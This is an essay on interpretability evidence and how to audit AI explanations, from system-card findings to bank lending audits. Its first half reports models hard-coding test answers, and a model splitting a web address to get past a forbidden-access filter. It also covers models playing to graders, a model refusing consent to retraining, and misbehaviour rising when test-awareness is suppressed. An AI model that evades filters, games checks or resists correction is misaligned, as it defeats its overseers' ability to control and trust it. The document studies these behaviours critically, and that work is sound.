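White-box tools helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On these models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made hardly any difference on models that had the same weaker training but had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

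A sparse autoencoder helped the agent identify one model's scepticism of AI regulation. With chat alone, the agent succeeded in one of 16 investigations. With the autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because active features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. But it succeeded in 14 when it used an activation oracle, and in 15 when it used prefilling with generated prompts.

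Other leads failed. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers. The autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general coding questions and missed the behaviour. Honesty steering produced false leads, because the steered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have. Their confessions were therefore not reliable evidence of a model's hidden state.

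The agent caused some of these failures. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the investigations that offered it, and a person or a stronger agent might also get more out of the activations. On the other hand, ten guesses is generous, and behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that emerge in ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and agent, so anyone can check these results, whereas outsiders cannot check the findings that Anthropic publishes about its own models.

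### A wrong number and a reply in Russian

Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports several investigations that combine methods for looking inside the model.

One investigation began when automated tests found the model misreporting a tool's output. The tool had returned 492 for a maths problem, but the model said it had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers considered whether the model was trying to deceive the user. They then computed an attribution graph, which showed two competing routes to an answer. One started from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result. The other, which determined the model's answer, started from an "ends in 91" feature that was active while the model was still reading the question. The researchers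 concluded that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and that its report came from this earlier computation rather than from an intention to deceive.

The graph is better evidence than the features, which had suggested a more alarming explanation. But Anthropic does not report suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492. Knowing where the number came from also doesn't establish the model's intent, since a model could take a number from its own calculation and still represent its report as false.

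Deception features became active just after the model wrote 491, and an activation oracle described the response as deceptive. Anthropic interprets this as the model recognising the discrepancy afterwards. These activations are weak evidence about why the model wrote 491, because both numbers were already in the text by then and the activations may show only that the model can detect a contradiction in what it has just processed.

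Another investigation looked at early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in other languages. One prompt began "Mom is sleeping in the next room and I'm sitting here drinking vodka", and the model replied in Russian. An autoencoder feature for Russia became active at the word "next", before the word "vodka" appeared, and the activation oracle's description of "next" also mentioned Russian. The researchers then examined five transcripts in which the model switched into five different languages. In each, the oracle's descriptions mentioned the eventual language long before the model used it, and more often than they mentioned other languages.

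The oracle, a fine-tuned early version of Opus 4.6, could have made its own guess about the user's nationality from activations that held little more than the prompt's words. The autoencoder feature makes this less likely for the Russian example. But Anthropic reports no intervention here either, and the model had switched languages in all five transcripts, so they don't show whether the same signs of Russian also appear when the model answers in English. If they do, they cannot fully explain the switch. A more direct test would be to suppress the Russia feature and count the Russian replies.

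### Suppressing the signs of a test

Anthropic intervened on Opus 4.6 to find out whether the model behaves well only because it recognises tests. The researchers recorded its activations on pairs of sentences, such as one about an AI "undergoing testing" and one about an AI having a conversation, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. They then suppressed the resulting direction in the model's activations during automated tests of its behaviour.

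Suppressing this direction reduced how often the model mentioned being tested and moderately increased its misbehaviour. The largest increases were in cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions in the system prompt. Suppressing three other test-related directions had much smaller effects, as did suppressing control directions from sentence pairs unrelated to testing, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing people for crimes, misbehaviour stayed near zero whichever direction the researchers suppressed.

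This supports a causal claim about one direction, but it is less clear what that direction represents, since only one of the four directions had a sizeable effect. If it represents the model's belief that it is being tested, the model may help with misuse more often in real use than in tests. Anthropic also considers that suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case the same process would protect real users.

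Outside testers examined only the model's behaviour, according to the summaries they gave Anthropic. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with an early version and found no sabotage of safety research. Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo would have needed further experiments to learn much.

### Is Claude Mythos 5 "aware" that it is breaking rules?

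Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which are one model with different safeguards, makes a stronger claim. According to its executive summary, the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and interpretability analyses indicate that it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The detailed findings limit this to "some cases". They also contain a claim about grader awareness, meaning internal signs that the model expects something to grade its work, for which the evidence is better:

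| | Awareness of breaking rules | Awareness of a grader |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | A natural-language autoencoder's descriptions of activations in selected transcripts | The same kind of descriptions for 50 random tokens per transcript, compared with probes |
| Intervention | None reported | Suppressing three grader-related directions, with a control direction |
| Interpretation | The model knows that what it is doing is off-limits | The representation affects how the model presents its work |

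In the clearest example of rule-breaking, the system prompt forbade direct internet access and a filter rejected the model's first attempt to fetch a web page. In its visible reasoning, the model proposed checking whether the network was reachable. Its next command split the web address into fragments, which would get the address past the filter. The autoencoder described the activations on these fragments as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter".

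That description of the command is accurate, but a programmer could have written it after reading the transcript. The autoencoder's description may therefore reflect what the text does rather than what the model represented about the rule. Researchers could test this by having the model process the same command in a session that allows internet access. If the descriptions stayed the same, they would be evidence that the model represents the technique, but not that it represents the technique as forbidden. The behaviour is stronger evidence than the activations here, since there is little reason to break up an address except to evade a filter.

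Anthropic warns that these autoencoders can hallucinate, and that their descriptions alone show only that the model associates its situation with a concept, not that it is reasoning about the concept or acting on it. Anthropic applies this warning to a conversation in which the model calmly refused to consent to retraining while the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned sabotage. The autoencoder may just have picked up themes from that conversation. The same could be true of a session about a forbidden web address, but the executive summary omits the warning.

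Anthropic found its examples by having an AI investigator search transcripts that probes and other checks had flagged as concerning. The investigator looked for conflicts between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. This is a sensible way to find problems, but it cannot show how common they are. To interpret the examples, readers would also need to know how often the same search finds apparent guilt in harmless transcripts.

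The summary makes a much more general claim than the published evidence supports. The evidence supports only the claim that, in some selected transcripts of undesirable behaviour, an autoencoder produced text describing the behaviour as a trick or a fabrication. The summary also misstated the model's alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic (2026) corrected to "very low" in a later edition to match the main text.

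### What steering adds, and what it leaves open

Anthropic studied grader awareness on a different version of Mythos 5, so the results may not hold for the released model. In some coding exercises used for training, the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned a grader, often when the surrounding text gave no sign of one. Suppressing the grader-related directions made the model less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, draw attention to its own good conduct, or declare that it had followed instructions. The model also earned less reward in such exercises.

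This goes beyond correlation, but the directions may represent more than a grader. Anthropic obtained them by comparing "The Assistant is writing code:" with longer sentences that also mentioned training. The control again used the sentences about the train, which are almost equally long and don't mention training. It can rule out that any small disturbance would have the same effect, but not that the mention of training or the difference in length contributed to it. A sentence about writing code in some other setting would have been a closer match.

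In another experiment, Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use. The same habits became less common, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly, so Anthropic concludes that other features of the prompts also affect these habits. Anthropic also tried to measure grader awareness with sparse autoencoders but could not, so a company that used only that method might have reported that there was none.

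### Do the measures match their names?

A measure can be repeatable and still not capture what its name suggests. Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 with probes, with a natural-language autoencoder, and by asking the model how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. The results correlated only weakly. Anthropic suggests that evaluation awareness may have several aspects, or that the measures may be noisy or flawed. A claim that a model has low evaluation awareness should therefore name the measure used, as with faithfulness scores.

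A monitor that read only the model's visible reasoning flagged far fewer training episodes for grader awareness than the autoencoder did. Either visible reasoning omits most of what the monitor is supposed to catch, or the autoencoder is unreliable as a way to fill those gaps. The probes gave higher readings on the transcripts that the autoencoder had marked, which favours the first explanation.

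The evaluators may also share the same mistakes. Claude models filtered and investigated the flagged transcripts and judged the autoencoder's descriptions, and Claude Mythos Preview reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment assessment. Agreement between models with similar training is weaker evidence than agreement between independent reviewers. Anthropic's staff did check the most concerning cases, and the UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests. Repeating the automated judgements with other companies' models would be a further check and would not require sharing any weights.

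Anthropic says it is still fairly confident that it can detect major problems. Its reasons are that earlier models behaved in real use much as its tests had predicted, that some of its tests draw on realistic internal data, and that steering Mythos 5 to suppress evaluation awareness had only a limited effect on its behaviour. These arguments are reasonable, but the first assumes that the new model resembles earlier ones, and the third depends on steering directions that may not capture everything about how the model recognises a test.

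These doubts also apply to later models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers to the earlier conclusion that Fable 5 posed very low risk and reports no new concerning alignment properties. If the tests of Fable 5 missed a problem, comparing Opus 5 with Fable 5 may not reveal it.

Outsiders can repeat part of this work. Fable 5 is publicly available and has the same weights as Mythos 5, so anyone could recreate the task with the forbidden web address and count how often the model splits up the address, although Fable's safeguards might pass some requests to another model. Reading or changing the activations requires Anthropic's cooperation. All of these findings come from one company, so they don't show how other developers examine their models.

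### Research at banks

There is much less published work on the companies that use these models. In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2025), who both work in quantitative analytics at the British bank Barclays, apply mechanistic interpretability to finance. They describe their paper as the first such application they know of. They list sentiment analysis, fraud detection and reducing bias among the relevant topics, but acknowledge that the approach is "not yet widely adopted".

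An earlier paper, *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models* (Golgoon, Filom and Kannan, 2024), is closer to the subject of loan refusals. The researchers prompted GPT-2 Small to identify possible violations of fair lending laws and examined its attention patterns. They presented this as an example of how such methods could help monitor compliance.

Attention patterns can suggest which words a model draws on when it processes a description of discrimination, but they don't show whether a different model discriminates when it decides on loans. A bank that wanted to tell a supervisor whether its lending model discriminates would need interventions on that model.

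## What should an audit of a deployed model's explanations cover?

Before testing a bank's lending model, an auditor should decide which results would count against the bank. An audit has eight things to establish:

| What to establish | Evidence that would satisfy an auditor | Finding that would fail the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The exact claim and its target | A statement that a test could prove false, such as "with no missed payments, the model would have approved this application" | The bank cannot say what it means by "main reason" |
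| The model version and the surrounding system | A record of the weights, prompt, retrieved documents, filters and human decisions behind the output, and a rerun that reproduces it | The bank tested another version, or an officer or a filter made the decision |
| Evidence of the right causal kind | Altered inputs for a claim about inputs, altered activations for a claim about internal steps | Only a correlation or the model's own account supports a causal claim |
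| Performance against null baselines and rival explanations | The stated reason predicts decisions on altered cases better than random reasons and rival reasons do | The method does as well on an untrained model, or another reason fits equally well |
| Coverage | The share of a random sample of decisions for which the explanation holds, with the failures listed | The bank picked the cases, or the failures cluster in one group |
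| Stability | The same reasons after rewordings that leave the facts unchanged, and new tests after every update | The main reason changes with the wording although the model's behaviour does not |
| Use by the intended reader | People who read the explanation make better decisions than people who don't | Readers become more confident but no more accurate |
| What remains unexplained | A stated remainder, with the questions that nobody tested | The bank presents a partial account as a complete one |

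An auditor first has to specify which claim the audit will test and which system the claim is about, because otherwise nobody can tell what a good test result would be evidence for.

### The claim and the system

Faithfulness measures can conflict, so an auditor's report should justify its choice of measure by the purpose of the notice and the rules on its content, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend. *A framework for auditing grounding claims* (2025), which concerns whether a system's symbols are connected to what they mean, similarly requires auditors to state the boundary of the system and cite their specification with the result, because audits with different specifications may reach different results.

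The boundary matters for a bank because something outside the model's weights may cause a refusal. Suppose the bank's prompt contains the line "be careful with applicants from these districts". An auditor who tested the model without that prompt might find that postcodes have no effect.

*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes an audit of hiring systems that use language models to screen résumés. The auditors varied candidates' qualifications, the order of presentation and identity cues. They also tested whether the systems respected users' permissions and how they handled instructions that candidates had placed in their own documents. Finally, they checked whether the stated reasons agreed with the résumé, but they note that this agreement does not show that the reasons are faithful to the model's internal computation. A system could correctly state that a candidate has no degree and still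 have rejected her for another reason.

### Checking the words against the scores

Many lenders would compute attributions and have a language model turn them into sentences, rather than get explanations from the scoring model itself. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built such a system on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. It averaged SHAP and LIME scores, then prompted a small language model to describe how the four highest-ranked factors changed the risk.

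In one audited case, the language model wrote that three of the four factors raised the applicant's risk, although the attributions had scored them as lowering it. Checking that the text mentioned only factors from the list would have missed this error, so an auditor also has to compare the direction of each effect with the attributions. Pratama and Tseng conclude that lenders must verify the text after the model has written it, because a careful prompt is not enough. They document a single failure in a model with only 2.7 billion parameters, so the case does not show how often a larger model would make this mistake. But the check takes little effort, and a notice that reverses a factor's direction could lead an applicant to make her position worse.

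The attributions were also uncertain. SHAP and LIME shared 80% of their ten most important features, but their rankings agreed only weakly. Even the 80% overlap is less impressive than it looks, because the model had only 17 input columns and two random selections of ten would share about 59% on average. An auditor who compared the overlap with a null baseline would notice this.

*Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model* (2026) describes another check on the text, in which the numbers have to add up to the model's estimate. Applied to the third bank's refusal, with the Shapley values for the short history and the missed payments, the sum is:

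0.2 (reference score) + 0.333 + 0.283 + remainder = 0.9

The remainder is about 0.083, which is the Shapley value of the postcode. Requiring a bank to print the remainder makes it harder to leave the postcode out. However, any set of contributions will add up if the remainder absorbs the error, so an auditor also has to check that the named factors are the influential ones.

### Coverage and stability

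A bank can make its explanations look reliable by leaving out the cases that are hard to test. Suppose an auditor randomly samples 1,000 refusal notices, each naming a change that would supposedly have led to approval. The auditor can create a realistic altered application for 800 of them, and the model approves 720. The bank could advertise a 90% success rate, but the tests confirmed only 72% of the notices. Another 8% were false, and 20% remain untested.

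Even 72% could hide a serious problem. If 60 of the 80 false notices went to applicants from a district with 100 refusals in the sample, at least 60% of the notices in that district were false. Lan and colleagues recommend testing on random or complete sets of cases and reporting negative results. A bank's report should break down the results by legally protected group.

Checking a claim that something never happens takes a much larger sample. If the postcode decided 1% of refusals, a random sample of 300 refusals would include none of those cases about one time in 20. For a bank with 50,000 refusals a year, that 1% would be 500 people. An auditor who suspects that the postcode affects decisions should also look for applications where it is likely to matter, such as those just above or below the cut-off.

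To test stability, an auditor can reorder or reword the same facts, run the model several times, and compare the reasons it gives. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) proposes measuring both stability under noise and fidelity to the model, then combining the results into one "Trust Score". It reports that near-perfect predictions did not guarantee sound explanations in a system that predicts food crises in Madagascar. An auditor should also report stability and fidelity separately, because a bank that printed "short credit history" on every notice would have perfectly stable explanations, many of them false. The reasons should also change after an update that changes how the model decides.

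### The audit of the loan notice

Suppose the third bank's notice gives a short credit history as the main reason, and the bank tells its supervisor that postcodes play no part in its decisions. The auditor confirms which model version and prompt the bank used, reproduces the score of 0.9, and finds that no officer or filter affected the outcome. Rewording the application hardly changes the score. The auditor then splits the bank's statements into claims that the eight scores can test:

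| Claim | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A short history is enough for a refusal by itself | The model scores 0.6 and refuses | Passes |
| The short history has the largest Shapley value | 0.333, against 0.283 for missed payments | Passes |
| Lengthening the history would lower the score more than any other single change | It lowers the score by 0.1, and removing the missed payments lowers it by 0.3 | Fails |
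| A longer history would have led to approval | The model scores 0.8 and refuses | Fails |
| Changing only the postcode would not have changed this applicant's score | The score stays at 0.9 | Passes |
| The postcode plays no part in the bank's decisions | With a long history and missed payments, the score is 0.3 in an average district and 0.8 in this one | Fails |

The auditor can test all six claims by changing the model's inputs, without access to its weights. One counterexample refutes the last claim, however small the postcode's average effect is.

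The notice is also a poor guide for its intended reader. The auditor could test this by showing it to people and asking what they would do in the applicant's place. Anyone who decided to wait for a longer credit history would be refused again, with a score of 0.8, and by then the postcode would determine the outcome.

An auditor could defend this finding:

> This finding applies to the model version and prompt that produced the refusal. The reference values are a long credit history, no missed payments and a postcode in an average district. A short credit history is enough for a refusal and has the largest Shapley value, so the bank may give it as a main reason. The bank may not present a longer history as the change that would help this applicant most, because removing the missed payments would lower the score further. Neither change alone would have led to approval, but both together would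 have. Changing only the postcode would not have changed this applicant's score, but the bank's statement that postcodes play no part in its decisions is false. The tests covered eight versions of one application and do not show how often the postcode decides an application, whether the model infers the district from other information, or how it computes the score.

The bank could correct the notice by giving both the short history and the missed payments as reasons and stating that the applicant would have had to change both. The corrected notice would be true, but it would still leave out the postcode. To find out how many people the postcode affects, the auditor would have to swap postcodes in a random sample of applications. The supervisor decides whether the bank may use postcodes at all.

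### A proposal for auditing mechanistic claims

If the bank's supplier claims to have found the circuit behind the refusals, the auditor has no agreed procedure to follow. Lan and colleagues want researchers to develop one. They propose an online platform where researchers would keep reviewing published findings and post replications, failed attempts and criticisms that now get lost in forum threads. Guidelines for auditors would grow out of these discussions. As a start, they list common pitfalls and a guideline for each, including these:

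| Pitfall | Guideline |
|---|---|
| An explanation looks right but fails on other data | Test it on altered inputs and on data of a different kind |
| Researchers show only favourable examples | Use random or complete data and report negative cases |
| Nobody tried the method where it should fail | Run it on random models or scrambled labels and check that the results get worse |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Intervene, and test whether the component is necessary and sufficient |
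| An autoencoder finds different features each time researchers train it | Train several and check which features recur |
| Another pathway takes over when researchers disable one | Disable several components in different combinations |
| Researchers read a human story into the model's internals | Describe what the components do and cause |

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with a study of a model that flags possible heart attacks from short descriptions of patients, though they name no real study. The auditors fix the model version and code, inspect the altered prompts, and reproduce the main results, and everything looks sound. Then they notice that the researchers measured success only by the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors compare "urgent" with "non-urgent" instead, several supposedly important components have no effect or the opposite effect.

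Patching a component can raise the probability of one label without moving the model towards that label over the other, because a language model also gives probability to other words. Suppose patching raises "urgent" from 20% to 30% and "non-urgent" from 40% to 60%. The probability of "urgent" has risen by half, but "non-urgent" is still twice as likely, so the component has not moved the model towards one label over the other. The auditors reject the study's central claim and ask for a repeat with a better measure.

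Lan and colleagues provide a ten-point checklist for claims about minimal circuits, which are circuits with no unnecessary parts. It covers evidence that the circuit is sufficient and necessary, its size, results on new data, interventions and null baselines. It also covers whether the researchers repeated the work with different random seeds and explored ties. A tie occurs when two components look equally dispensable, and it matters because the choice of which to remove first can lead to a different circuit.

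Lan and colleagues had a language model apply the checklist to a toy explanation of indirect object identification. The explanation passed eight checks and failed those on seeds and ties. The language model only checked whether the written explanation contained evidence for each point, without rerunning any experiments, and they do not report how its verdicts compare with those of human experts. The checklist also has no item on the choice of measure, so the heart attack study could have passed despite the flaw that invalidated it.

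Under another part of the proposal, researchers would link each claim to the plots, experiments and assumptions behind it, and software would score the claim's support from 0 to 1. If somebody refuted an assumption, the score of every claim that relied on it would fall, and people who followed those claims would get a warning. In the loan audit, every verdict depends on the bank having used the version the auditor tested, so all of them would lose their support if the bank's records later showed otherwise. Lan and colleagues list the variables that such software could use for minimal circuits, but report no results from running it. They want people to make the final judgement because the scores are only estimates.

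The platform is also untested and, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge, has no active users yet. They write that nobody should adopt or trust an audit system before researchers have tested and refined it in practice. They also warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, since the list may lack the test that matters. For now, an auditor can use their guidelines to find missing evidence, but a supplier should not be able to present a completed checklist as proof.

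### Can an explanation be complete?

The audit of the loan notice leaves a good deal unexplained, and a supervisor might ask for a complete explanation instead. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, argue that this is often impossible. They prove that four conditions cannot all hold together:

| Condition | What it means in the proof |
|---|---|
| The environment is complex | On average, even the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input is long. The length of that program is called the output's Kolmogorov complexity |
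| The model performs well | It gives correct outputs a high probability |
| The explanation is interpretable | It is short, which is necessary for people to understand it but not enough |
| The explanation is completely faithful | A program chosen in advance can compute the model's output probabilities from it, as precisely as anyone wants |

The proof turns the explanation into part of a computer program:

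1. If the explanation is completely faithful, a fixed program can use it to compute the probability the model gives to every possible output.
2. A standard coding method can then give likely outputs short codes. An output with a probability of 1/1,024 needs about ten bits.
3. The explanation, the code for the correct output and the fixed programs that read them together form a program that produces the correct output.
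4. This program cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does so.

Leaving out a small logarithmic term, and measuring everything in bits, this gives:

length of explanation + length of code ≥ complexity of correct output − constant

If the model performs well, the code is short, but if the correct output is also complex, the explanation has to be long. The model's code and weights are always a completely faithful explanation, but nobody can read them. By Suzuki and Wang's figures, a fairly small model with seven billion parameters at eight bits each has 56 billion bits of weights. They put the reading rate of a person who reads day and night at about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights once would take about 14 years.

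The result is weaker for a single loan decision than it is in general. A program can always print an output in full, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length, and for the single word "refuse" the inequality sets no meaningful limit on the explanation. The limit could be serious if one explanation had to cover a million varied applications, because there may be no short program that produces all the correct answers. But nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so a bank cannot establish that lending is complex enough for the theorem to matter. Suzuki and Wang only hypothesize that no short program can match what large language models do, and cite the long failure of earlier systems to write good text.

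Under the theorem, a bank could still use a simpler model and accept worse predictions, or explain only the part of the model's behaviour that matters for a particular purpose. The table of eight scores, for example, is complete for the eight versions of the application it covers. Suzuki and Wang recommend partial explanations for most uses and want regulators to assume that explanations will remain incomplete. They did not study how good a partial explanation can be, so the theorem does not rule out one that is right 95% of the time.

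It also doesn't excuse the third bank's false claim about postcodes, which was short and easy to test. An explanation can be incomplete without saying anything false.
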